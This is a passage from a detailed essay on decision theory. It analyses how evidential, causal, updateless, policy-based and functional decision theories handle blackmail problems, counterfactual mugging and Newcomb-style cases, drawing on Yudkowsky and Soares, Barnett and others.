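Both repairs have drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the repairs also lead EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and many evidentialists favor EDT because it takes only one. Isaacs and Levinstein object that a ratifiability requirement sometimes forbids every act. In a well-known case, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already chosen to go to either Damascus or Aleppo, based on an accurate prediction of where the man will be. Whichever city the man chooses, he will then wish to be in the other. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argues that self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree,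 because even ideal followers of the two theories would sometimes act differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless consider the smoking lesion a bad test of EDT. It requires an agent that doesn't know what it wants. It also requires other people to decide differently from the agent, because if everyone followed EDT and reasoned this way, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

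### Does self-knowledge help with the letter?

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in an earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer XOR blackmail to the smoking lesion for two reasons. The target needn't be uncertain about its own desires, and the tickle defence doesn't apply. Payers and refusers both want money and a sound house, so a target can't tell whether it has termites by examining its desires.

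Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that EDT pays even if the target has perfect self-knowledge and already knows that it will pay. Paying is ratifiable because the predictor is never wrong, so a refusal, however unlikely, would still prove that there were termites.

This argument depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the target has decided to pay, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its hand will slip and it will refuse. If the predictor foresees slips, a slip proves that the house has termites, and the argument works. If she foresees only decisions, the letter already proves that the house has no termites. A slip would then save $1,000 and reveal nothing, so the decision to pay is not ratifiable. The decision to refuse is ratifiable, because the letter then proves that the house has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to the loss.

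A predictor who is infallible about acts foresees slips, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the case as they describe it. But the repair in Newcomb's problem fails with such a predictor. If she foresees slips there, taking the second box on impulse would be evidence that box B is empty, and taking one box is ratifiable after all. So a follower of EDT with complete self-knowledge either takes one box and pays when it gets the letter, or takes two boxes and refuses to pay, depending on which kind of predictor it faces. Self-knowledge does not give it the combination Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is to take one box and refuse to pay.

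The predictor need not be infallible. Suppose she forecasts the act with 99% accuracy, and her mistakes are independent of the target's choice and of whether its house has termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about one in 10,000 if the target pays and 50% if it refuses. The expected loss is about $1,100 from paying and $500,000 from refusing, so EDT recommends paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the only way to stop EDT from paying is to make the target certain in advance that it will refuse. The expected value of paying is then undefined, because EDT would have to condition on an event of probability zero. They cite James Joyce's objection that a theory of rational choice should not need someone else to work out the best act and then convince the agent that it will perform it.

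Their cosmic ray problem shows that near-certainty can also cause trouble. An agent can take either $1 or $100. It is almost sure that it will take the $1, and believes it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck its brain, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. The agent's act is a collider, because its normal disposition and the cosmic ray are both causes of the act. Given what the agent believes about its disposition, taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray and so of a net loss of $900. EDT therefore takes the $1. CDT takes the $100, since doing so doesn't cause cosmic rays.

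### Replies on behalf of EDT

An evidentialist can accept that paying is a mistake and attribute it to when the calculation is made. Updateless EDT chooses a policy using the probabilities held before the letter arrives. It refuses to pay because the expected loss is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. For this reason Abram Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, denies that XOR blackmail favours causal reasoning as such. But updateless EDT abandons EDT's rule of conditioning on everything observed, and whether an agent that has read the letter may evaluate its choice this way is a separate question.

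Demski also looks for a coherent version of the smoking lesion that updateless EDT still gets wrong. He imagines equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind gains 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other loses 1. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100. The robots use their preferences to choose but cannot inspect them, so they feel no tickle. Every robot also occasionally smokes at random.

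If the smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence of being a smoke-lover, and under EDT they would stop. But they would start again if they smoked only as often as the other robots, since smoking would then be no evidence of their type. They are indifferent when they smoke at one and a half times the random rate. At that rate 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so smoking raises a robot's probability of destruction from 50% to 60%, which exactly cancels the 10 units of pleasure. The smoke-lovers therefore give up nearly all their smoking to avoid evidence that they will be destroyed. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help them, because there was no earlier point at which knowing less would have been useful.

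Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed. He tentatively suggests that EDT and CDT would agree if agents could condition on everything that goes into their decisions, and that CDT compensates for what they cannot observe by cutting the links that such knowledge would have screened off. This explanation fits the smoking lesion well, but it fits XOR blackmail only if knowing the inputs is enough to determine the forecast, which it is not when the predictor foresees random slips.

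Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, disputes the charge of news management itself. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he thinks a theory would deserve to be called ostrich-like if it recommended tampering directly with one's beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that, because taking the pill would be no evidence that things were better, even though someone who believed it worked would expect to feel better.

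Ahmed and Huw Price also defend EDT by pointing out that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers. In XOR blackmail, as in mechanical blackmail, a comparison of average returns depends on who is counted. Paying does better on average among people who have received the letter, while refusing does better among everyone who has heard the rumour. EDT uses the first average because it conditions on everything observed, but whether to condition this way is what is in dispute.

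Isaacs and Levinstein argue against EDT with the case of the prisoner and the warning light, which does not require an unusual predictor. The prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture or free him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% if they are going to torture him and 10% if they are going to free him. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

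The red light he sees is a collider, because either the coin or a payment in an earlier round could have turned it red. Paying now is evidence that he has paid before, and an earlier payment would partly explain the light. Isaacs and Levinstein work through a variant in which a second coin makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. In that variant, paying lowers his probability of torture from 90% to about 87%. Under EDT, he should pay if he dreads torture enough, even though people who pay are tortured just as often as people who do not.

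The tickle defence fails here because the evidence comes from the prisoner's actual choice, not from any feeling that precedes it. Isaacs and Levinstein allow that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict. Their case also depends on how to reason when unsure which round it is, though the variant with bright and dim lights is meant to remove the most contested assumption.

Other evidentialists defend acting on correlations of this kind. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes a game with two buttons, A and B, and recommends pressing A. A predictor who is always right has said that everyone who presses A carries a gene for living to 100, and that everyone who presses B carries a gene that causes death from cancer at about 40. Knowing one's reasons for pressing A would not screen off the gene, because the prediction covers people who press A for those same reasons. This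 answers the tickle defence but not the causal theorist's complaint, since pressing A does not give anyone a gene.

*Egan and Agents*, by Daniel Dohrn, proposes a modified EDT instead. The agent looks for any feature it cares about that is correlated with its act but causally independent of the act, then compares its options on the hypothesis that this feature is fixed. With the state of the house held fixed, paying always costs $1,000 more than not paying. But the agent needs causal knowledge to apply this test, and one of EDT's attractions was that it didn't require any.

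### Reading the graph

One can work out whether an observation makes the act uninformative or informative by drawing the causal graph, marking everything the agent has observed, and tracing each path between the act and whatever else affects the outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is closed if it is closed at any variable along it. Observing a variable closes the path there if the variable is a link in a chain or a common cause. Where two arrows on the path meet at a variable, the path is closed there until the agent observes that variable or one of its effects.

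| Case | Path | Effect of the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | act ← disposition → forecast → program | Learning that the program is running settles the end of the path, so the act gives no news about it |
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | act ← disposition → forecast → box B | The agent observes nothing on the path, which stays open |
| Smoking lesion | act ← craving ← lesion → cancer | Noticing the craving closes the path |
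| XOR blackmail | act ← disposition → letter ← termites | Reading the letter opens the path |

For XOR blackmail, Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from the predictor's decision to the act, since the target has something to decide only if the predictor writes. This creates a second path between the termites and the act, act ← letter ← termites. Reading the letter closes this path, because here the letter is a link in a chain, but opens the path through the disposition.

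Exact knowledge of its own disposition would let the target close that path too, provided the graph is complete. If the predictor foresees slips, the graph also needs a variable for their cause, with arrows to the act and the letter. This adds the path act ← slip → letter ← termites, which stays open even if the target knows its disposition exactly.

EDT counts every open path, while CDT counts only the effects that run forward along the arrows from the act. In XOR blackmail, the only such effect of paying is the loss of $1,000.

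## Choosing a policy as if the threat had not yet been seen

EDT and CDT are both updateful, meaning that the target compares paying with refusing using the probabilities it holds after seeing the letter. An updateless target makes the comparison using the probabilities it held before the letter came. It refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail, even though it accepts that the letter has arrived.

### The updateless rule

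The agent starts from its prior, which here means the probabilities it held before the observation. It gives each policy π the value

V(π) = Σ_w P(w | π) × u(w),

where w ranges over the possible courses of events and u(w) is the value of each. It picks the policy with the highest value, then performs whatever act that policy assigns to what it has actually observed.

Suppose again that the threatener recognises every payer and mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. Then

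V(pay if threatened) = 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000,

V(refuse if threatened) = 0.9999 × $0 + 0.0001 × (−$1,000,000) = −$100.

Refusing is the better policy, so the target refuses. The term 0.9999 × $0 represents the branch in which no letter comes. A target holding the letter knows that this branch did not happen but still gives it a weight of 0.9999. If the target gave it no weight, the other branch would have a weight of 1, refusing would be worth −$1,000,000, and the target would pay.

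An updateless agent still learns from experience, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. For example, an updateless target offered an even-money bet that the program is running will accept if it has received a letter and decline if it hasn't, because that is the best policy for such bets.

In most situations the two ways of choosing agree. Suppose that the agent's policy has no bearing on which observation it makes, and that what it would do after one observation has no bearing on what happens after another. The value of a policy then splits into one term for each observation x:

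V(π) = Σ_x P(x) × E(u | x, π(x)).

Each term depends on only one of the policy's acts, so the agent maximises the total by choosing, for each observation, the act with the highest expected value given that observation. An updateful agent does the same. Mechanical blackmail is an exception because the probability of a letter depends on how the target would respond to one.

### Wei Dai's proposal and counterfactual blackmail

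The rule in this form comes from the online forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that knows its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y.

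McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. Each mapping gets the score

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the weight it has if the agent implements f. The algorithm does this calculation without looking at any input. It can then store the best mapping and simply look up its answer when X arrives.

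Dai's first version chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai later changed this because it could leave agents unable to coordinate. For example, two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating, and win $10 only if they choose differently. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer A to B, and the other copy reasons identically. A mapping from labels to choices that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2 wins the money. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but as far as they can tell, this matters only in problems with several agents.

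Soares and Fallenstein applied the idea to threats. They credited it to Dai and, before him, to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among overall policies. In their counterfactual blackmail case, an updateless trading agent that sees the virus reasons that it should refuse, because refusing is the best policy for that situation. Since the researcher predicts perfectly, a policy of refusing loses nothing, while a policy of paying loses $100 million.

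One argument for choosing policies is that an agent can only gain by doing so. Updating on every observation and then picking the best act is itself a policy, so an agent that searches all policies will find it whenever it is best. This is true by construction if policies are scored using the prior. But a target that has already received a letter scores refusing at −$1,000,000, and the argument gives it no reason to return to the earlier score. This is the same disagreement as before, about whether to count all targets or only those who received letters.

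### How well the threatener has to predict

Let e be the chance that the threatener wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of paying loses $1,000, and a policy of refusing loses e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. The probability of meeting such a threatener doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of the threshold. If the error rate e is 0.0009 (0.09%), refusing loses $900 on average, and FDT recommends refusing, as the updateless rule does. They also state that FDT recommends paying if the error rate is 0.011%. This is inconsistent with their payoffs, since refusing would lose only $110 on average at that rate. They may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would lose $1,100.

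For other amounts, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm. In counterfactual blackmail, it is $100 million divided by $150 million, or two thirds. The trading agent should therefore refuse even if the researcher mistakes 60% of refusers for payers, because its average loss would be $90 million, less than the $100 million demand.

A threatener may also overlook some payers. In that case, refusing is better in mechanical blackmail only if payers receive letters more than 1,000 times as often as refusers. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, who is right 99% of the time, falls far short of this. If she took up blackmail, a policy of paying would lose

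0.99 × $1,000 = $990,

and a policy of refusing would lose

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

An updateless target would take only box B from this predictor and would also pay her blackmail, so following the rule doesn't always mean resisting threats.

A threatener this inaccurate would often have no reason to send letters, because she also loses $1,000,000 whenever a refuser lets the program run. If half of 20,000 targets would refuse, her mistakes would cost her $100 million and she would collect only about $10 million from the payers. But if only 200 would refuse, she would lose $2 million and collect nearly $20 million. She can therefore make money when refusers are rare, and an updateless target in such a population should pay.

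### Threateners who don't predict

Some threateners may make no forecast, perhaps because they are spiteful or would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares do not calculate what happens if the target might meet such a threatener, but doing so requires only a small extension of their arithmetic.

Let u be the share of threateners who threaten everyone, and suppose that the rest predict perfectly. A payer always gets a letter and loses $1,000. A refuser gets one only from an indiscriminate threatener, and so loses u × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better if u is below the demand divided by the harm.

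| Demand | Harm | Refusing is the better policy if u is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $100 million | $150 million | about 67% |

If the remaining threateners also make mistakes at rate e, a refuser gets a letter with probability u + (1 − u) × e, and refusing is the better policy only if that probability is below the same threshold. When the demand is tiny compared with the harm, a few indiscriminate threateners or mistakes can therefore make paying the better policy. In mechanical blackmail, one indiscriminate threatener in 500 is enough.

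Suppose u is 0.05%. Refusing then loses $500 on average, so it is still the better policy. Now a target that is going to refuse receives a letter. Anyone who predicts its response would have left it alone, so the letter must come from someone who threatens everybody. The target can be certain that no policy would have prevented this threat, yet the updateless rule requires it to refuse and lose $1,000,000.

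A more detailed policy might avoid this. If indiscriminate threateners send a recognisable circular, the target can pay when it receives one and refuse any other demand. Its average loss falls from $500 to 50 cents. But this works only if a threatener who predicts cannot copy the circular. If she can, she will send it to every target with this policy, and each will lose $1,000.

### Counterfactual mugging

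In mechanical blackmail, a policy of refusing prevents most threats. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published on LessWrong in March 2009, the agent's policy doesn't affect which branch the agent ends up in. Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses the following version.

A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, so he explains the setup and asks for the $5.

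Under both CDT and EDT, the agent takes the result of the toss into account, sees that paying would leave it $5 poorer and gain it nothing, and keeps the money. An updateless agent gives the policy of paying a value of

0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50,

compared with zero for refusing. It hands over the $5. The forecasts can be very poor without changing this. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a reward on heads by more than five in a million.

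LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent here, because their followers would agree to pay if asked before the toss but refuse if asked after it. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the agent's decision has consequences in both the heads and tails branches. The branches have equal weight, and an updateless agent keeps those weights after learning that it is in the tails branch.

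With a perfect predictor, someone whose policy is to refuse blackmail never receives the letter, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the target's reasoning about the unthreatened branch turns out to be correct. This reply doesn't work for counterfactual mugging, because however well the psychologist predicts, half of all agents who would pay lose $5 for the sake of a fortune they know they will never receive.

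Barnett considers the objection that it is irrational for an agent to give weight to a world it knows it is not in. Barnett accepts this consequence but admits having no compelling argument for it in this case. Barnett supports it with Parfit's hitchhiker, where an agent who sets aside the observation that it has reached the city will pay the driver, so it can make a believable promise to pay and survive.

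The comparison helps less than it seems to. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because they were going to pay, whereas someone who pays the psychologist has received nothing. A target who refuses after getting a blackmail letter is like the person who pays the psychologist, since a policy of refusing usually prevents blackmail, but that benefit has gone to others. One could consistently repay the driver for a benefit received and still decline to pay for benefits that exist only in other branches.

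Barnett also replies to the worry that a fraudster could exploit the policy by tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then approaching the agent. This would be a different problem because the fraudster gives nothing away in any branch, so an updateless agent that knows what he is doing keeps its $5.

The updateless rule also assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do after an observation it never makes. In the heads branch, the psychologist's prediction about whether the agent would pay has to be right or wrong, even though nobody requests the payment. If the agent is a program, he can find out by running it on the input "tails". It is less clear that such a fact exists for a person who might decide either way depending on their mood.

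### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett builds these ideas into a theory called policy-based causal decision theory. It evaluates acts by their causal effects, as CDT does, but applies the *do* operator to the agent's policy and not to the act itself. If π_a is the policy of doing *a* in the present problem, the value of *a* is

Σ_o P(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) × U(o),

where o ranges over the possible outcomes. In mechanical blackmail, the policy is a cause of the forecast, so setting it to "refuse" makes the threat improbable by ordinary causation. The sum doesn't condition on the letter, because Barnett holds that the agent should ignore what it has observed about anything that happened after its policy came into being and before its act.

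One objection is that an agent can't choose its policy, because the policy determines its choices. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each consisting of a problem and an act, so anyone free to choose the act in a given problem is thereby free to choose among policies that differ on that problem. Barnett concedes that a follower of CDT could accept this and still regard the policy's other effects as irrelevant.

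Another objection is that the theory answers the wrong question, because knowing what kind of agent to become before Newcomb's problem doesn't help someone decide what to do once the boxes are in front of them. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act in the present problem and only calculates its value differently. This reply shows that the theory addresses the right question, but not that its calculation is correct.

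Barnett takes more trouble over the principle that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as if one had done so. The principle fails in a case based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. The agent can't remember whether it registered, and gives this a probability of p. Joining is worth

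p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50,

so the agent should join only if p is at least one half. But the best overall plan was to register and then join. An agent that carried out its part of the best plan regardless would join even if p were 10%, at an expected loss of $40.

Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they differ about the act now under consideration. The only available policies are then "join" and "don't join", and the probability of having registered is p under both. Barnett responds to the objection that this restriction is ad hoc by arguing that an agent who is truly unsure whether it registered already treats the registration as something its policy does not control.

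The same reasoning limits what a recent convert to updateless thinking can do about a threat. Suppose the threatener studied a target who would have paid, and the target became convinced of the updateless rule only after the threatener's letter arrived. Unless the threatener foresaw the conversion, the new policy did not affect her forecast. The target is then like someone who never registered at the gym. Refusing would lose $999,000 more than paying, and it would not be part of any policy that kept threats away.

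Barnett's last problem is a story that Derek Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him, and the robber gives up. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Barnett thinks the man's conduct under the drug is not irrational by the policy-based standard, because it is part of the best available plan.

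An updateless agent would still need the drug, because the robber cannot predict the agent's policy, so the agent has to display it. Choosing as if the threat had not yet been seen protects a target only from opponents who can find out, before they act, that the target would choose this way.

### When the policy begins

Soares and Fallenstein think that adding policy selection to CDT is not enough. In their retro blackmail example, the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has stolen a copy of its original code, so its present policy has no causal effect on how the copy behaves. Let p be the probability that she will deploy the virus. A CDT agent reasons that it would lose p × $150 million if it rewrote itself to refuse payment, but only p × $100 million if it stayed as it is. They estimate that if the agent is sure the virus is coming, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid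 the rewrite. They argue that CDT with policy selection makes the same mistake.

Barnett disagrees about when the agent's policy begins, and takes the policy to be the original source code, which existed before the theft and causes both what the copy does and what the agent does now. If the agent applies the *do* operator to that code, a policy of refusing prevents the blackmail.

Barnett proposes that the agent's policy begins with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this might be a file or a sketch of the code on a napkin. Requiring the thing to implement the procedure rules out the initial state of a deterministic universe, which also settles what the agent will do. If that state counted as the agent's policy, the agent would be choosing among entire histories of the world.

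The proposal has some odd consequences. In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, so each agent's choice of policy controls what the other does. In another example, the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently produce the same algorithm. Each agent's policy now begins with its own student's design and has no effect on the other agent, although the two programs are just as similar as in the first example.

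Under Barnett's theory, whether the target should pay depends on how the threatener got her model of the target. If she copied the target's code, a policy of refusing deters her. If she happened to write the same program herself, her forecast is equally accurate, but the target's policy did not cause it, so the target should pay. Functional decision theory gives the same recommendation in both cases.

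The boundary between a policy and the things that influence it is also uncertain. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that counted the lesion as part of its policy would believe it controls whether it gets cancer, and would give up smoking for no benefit. Barnett finds it intuitive to treat the lesion as only an influence on the policy, but acknowledges that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

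### How much knowledge to set aside

Retro blackmail shows that an agent sometimes has to reason from a time earlier than just before the letter, and it isn't obvious how much earlier. In Christopher Meacham's theory, which Barnett discusses, agents evaluate policies by the probabilities they ought to have had with no evidence at all. Barnett objects that Meacham doesn't explain why such probabilities should guide a choice made now. Following Preston Greene, Barnett argues that cases like Newcomb's problem call for reasoning from an earlier time, which doesn't require forgetting everything one knows.

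The choice of prior can change which policy is better. Suppose a second psychologist tosses no coin and gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would keep the $5 in exactly the agent's present situation. With no evidence, the agent might consider itself equally likely to meet either psychologist. If it meets each with probability r, a policy of paying is worth r × $499,997.50 and a policy of keeping the money is worth r × $1,000,000, so keeping it is better.

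Suppose the agent learned long ago that the second psychologist does not exist. It pays if its prior includes that knowledge. If its prior dates from before it learned this, it keeps the $5 to earn a reward from someone it now knows does not exist. Similarly, a target reasoning from few facts might assign some probability to a being that punishes everyone who refuses blackmail. Whether refusing is the better policy would then depend on how probable the target would have considered such a being before it knew anything about the world.

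Barnett's cut-off gives a definite answer by having the agent use what it knows about events before its policy began and set aside what it has observed since. But the answer then depends on when the agent was created. If the psychologist tossed his coin the day after a programmer wrote the agent's code, the agent pays. If he tossed it the day before, the agent treats tails as settled and keeps the $5. The programmer, if asked before the toss, would have wanted the agent to pay in both cases.

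### Calculations and unforeseen possibilities

So far, the knowledge that an agent sets aside has been empirical, such as how a coin landed or whether a letter came, but an agent can also learn by calculating. Suppose the psychologist replaces the coin with a remote digit of pi and asks for $5 if the digit is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives a probability of one half to its being even. Afterwards, it knows that the digit is even and could not have been odd. An agent that is updateless only about empirical facts keeps its money. One that is also logically updateless pays, because it decides using the probabilities it had before the calculation.

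Martín Soto has explained why the logical version is harder to make sense of. With a real coin, the predictor can run the agent's algorithm on the observations "heads" and "tails" without contradiction. With a digit of pi, the agent may calculate the digit itself and discover that what the predictor told it is false. To prevent this, the predictor would have to falsify part of the agent's own reasoning, and nobody has a principled way to choose which part.

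An agent can't set aside all of its logical knowledge, since it needs arithmetic to compare policies. It has to keep enough knowledge to choose a policy, but not so much that it has already calculated what its opponent will do.

The distinction matters for threats when the target can examine the threatener's program. Suppose the target works out from the code, before any letter arrives, that this threatener will threaten it whatever the target's policy is. The target has deduced this rather than observed it. If it takes the result into account, it will pay. If it instead decides using the uncertainty it had before the analysis, it may well refuse. A target might therefore prefer to settle its policy before thinking too carefully about its opponent, and if both sides do this, the result is a commitment race.

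Another problem arises if the target's prior left something out. Suppose the target decided to refuse without ever having thought of threateners who threaten everybody. It gave them no probability, so a strictly updateless target keeps refusing after it discovers that they exist. Open-minded updatelessness is a variant designed for such discoveries. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what probability it would have given that possibility if it had thought of it at the start, and then uses the corrected prior to choose a policy.

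If the target in mechanical blackmail decides that, before any letter came, it would have put the share of indiscriminate threateners at 5%, it switches to paying, because refusing would lose $50,000 on average. It still doesn't treat the letter's arrival as a reason to raise that figure. In practice, correcting the earlier estimate is hard to separate from updating on the letter, because the letter may be what first makes the target think of indiscriminate threateners, and it is also evidence that one of them has found the target. A clever threatener could exploit this by describing possibilities the target had overlooked that make paying look like the better policy.

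### An agent with no earlier moment

People often defend the updateless rule by pointing out that the agent would have bound itself to refuse if it had had the chance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating these choices as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. On this view, a target can accept CDT's conclusion that paying has the better outcome and still refuse out of loyalty to a plan its earlier self would have made.

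But some agents have no past self to cooperate with. For example, someone might switch on a program for the first time with the blackmail letter already in its input. The program held no probabilities before the letter, and there was never a time when it would have bound itself.

Dai's formulation can accommodate this program. All of the program's memories and sensory data belong to the input X, while the prior it uses to score policies is part of its source code, so the prior need not match any belief the program once held. The program can calculate the best policy from that prior and refuse even the first demand it sees. Dai's formulation doesn't specify which prior a programmer should give it.

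On Barnett's theory, whether a program should pay depends on when the programmer wrote its code. If the code existed before the threatener made her forecast, and she consulted it, the program's policy influenced her and the program should refuse. But if a company wrote the program to deal with a demand it had already received, nothing that implemented the program's policy existed when the threatener made her forecast. She may have accurately predicted what kind of program the company would write, but then her forecast was about the company. Barnett does not extend an agent's control to the people who wrote its code, so the program should pay.

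## Changing the output of one's decision procedure after the observation

On Barnett's theory, a target should pay a threatener who happened to write its program independently, because its policy did not cause her forecast. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, letting everything that depends on that output vary with it. If the threatener made her forecast by working out what that procedure would do, the forecast depends on the output, even though the policy did not cause it.

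### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads one display knows what the other shows, because both devices compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between each device's behaviour and that function subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* attributes the match to logical rather than causal reasons.

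Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators are pink by coincidence, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence, however, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

A decision procedure is also a function, which takes the agent's beliefs, desires and observations and returns an act. A threatener who works through the target's procedure in her head, on paper or in a simulation is like the second calculator, so a follower of FDT treats her forecast as varying with the procedure's output. A lesion does not depend on the output of the smoker's procedure, so a follower of FDT holds it fixed. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes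 in the smoking lesion problem.

If a function returns "pay" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Choosing this way therefore requires the target to suppose, when it considers refusing, that the function returns something else. A conditional about what would hold if a fixed computation had a different output is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible" for any conditional that starts from an impossibility.

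### Two equations

Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT and FDT in matching form, as equations (3) and (4) of their paper:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph of what depends on what, and x is what it has observed. "Argmax_a" means "the act *a* that makes the following expression largest". A CDT agent's graph contains only causal arrows, whereas an FDT agent's graph also shows what depends on the outputs of functions.

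FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the second equation. On the left it is the act the agent chooses, and on the right it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its own procedure. The agent can have a variable for the output before knowing its value, so the equation isn't viciously circular. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

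The *do* operator sets a physical act in the CDT equation and the output of a decision procedure in the FDT equation. CDT also conditions on the observation, while FDT uses it only to select which variable to set. A target that has received a letter sets FDT(P, G, letter), and one that has received nothing sets FDT(P, G, no letter). An agent following FDT therefore uses the letter to identify which output it is setting, but still includes the branch without a threat in its calculation.

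In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggests a less combative description of FDT. On this view, existing decision theories are not wrong, but their users have been unable to formalise problems that contain very accurate predictors. Most of the work would then be in drawing the graph, because standard methods can find the answer once FDT has supplied the formalisation.

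### The graph for mechanical blackmail

The FDT graph has one variable for the procedure's output given a letter and another for its output given no letter. Its arrows represent the following dependences:

- The forecast depends on the output given a letter, because the threatener is predicting how the target would respond to one.
- The program and the letter depend on the forecast, because she starts the program only if she expects payment.
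- The act depends on both outputs and on whether a letter came. If it came, the output given a letter controls the act. Otherwise the other output does.
- The losses depend on the program and the act.

No arrow runs from the act to the forecast. The act depends on the letter, which depends on the forecast, so such an arrow would create a loop, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They avoid loops by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, which already specifies an act for every observation the agent might make.

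A target holding the letter compares two interventions on what its decision procedure outputs given a letter. If it sets the output to "pay", the threatener predicts payment and starts the program. If it sets the output to "refuse", she predicts refusal and does nothing, except when she errs. The expected losses are the same as under the updateless rule, so FDT also recommends refusing.

In nearly all the scenarios that make refusing look good, the target never gets a letter and so never refuses anything. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is based on his referee report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz objects to their describing these scenarios as what would happen if the target refused. In ordinary English, that phrase only covers scenarios in which the target does refuse. He advises them to drop such claims and say that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that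 FDT outputs it, whether or not the agent then performs it.

The objection is about more than wording. James Joyce proved a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on rational preference and belief, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the theorem applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because the theorem requires an act to be performed in the scenarios used to evaluate that act.

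### Transparent Newcomb, and an extra condition

The same method recommends taking only box B in the transparent Newcomb problem, even when the agent can see the $1,000,000 inside. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Let q be the probability that the procedure would take both boxes if box B were empty. If the agent sets the output given a full box to "take one", its expected winnings are

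0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

If it sets this output to "take both", they are

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

An agent that sees an empty box B does better by taking both, so q should be 1. The totals are then $990,010 and $11,000.

Although these sums follow equation (4), the expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print just before them does not. It reads

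E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a), OBS = full),

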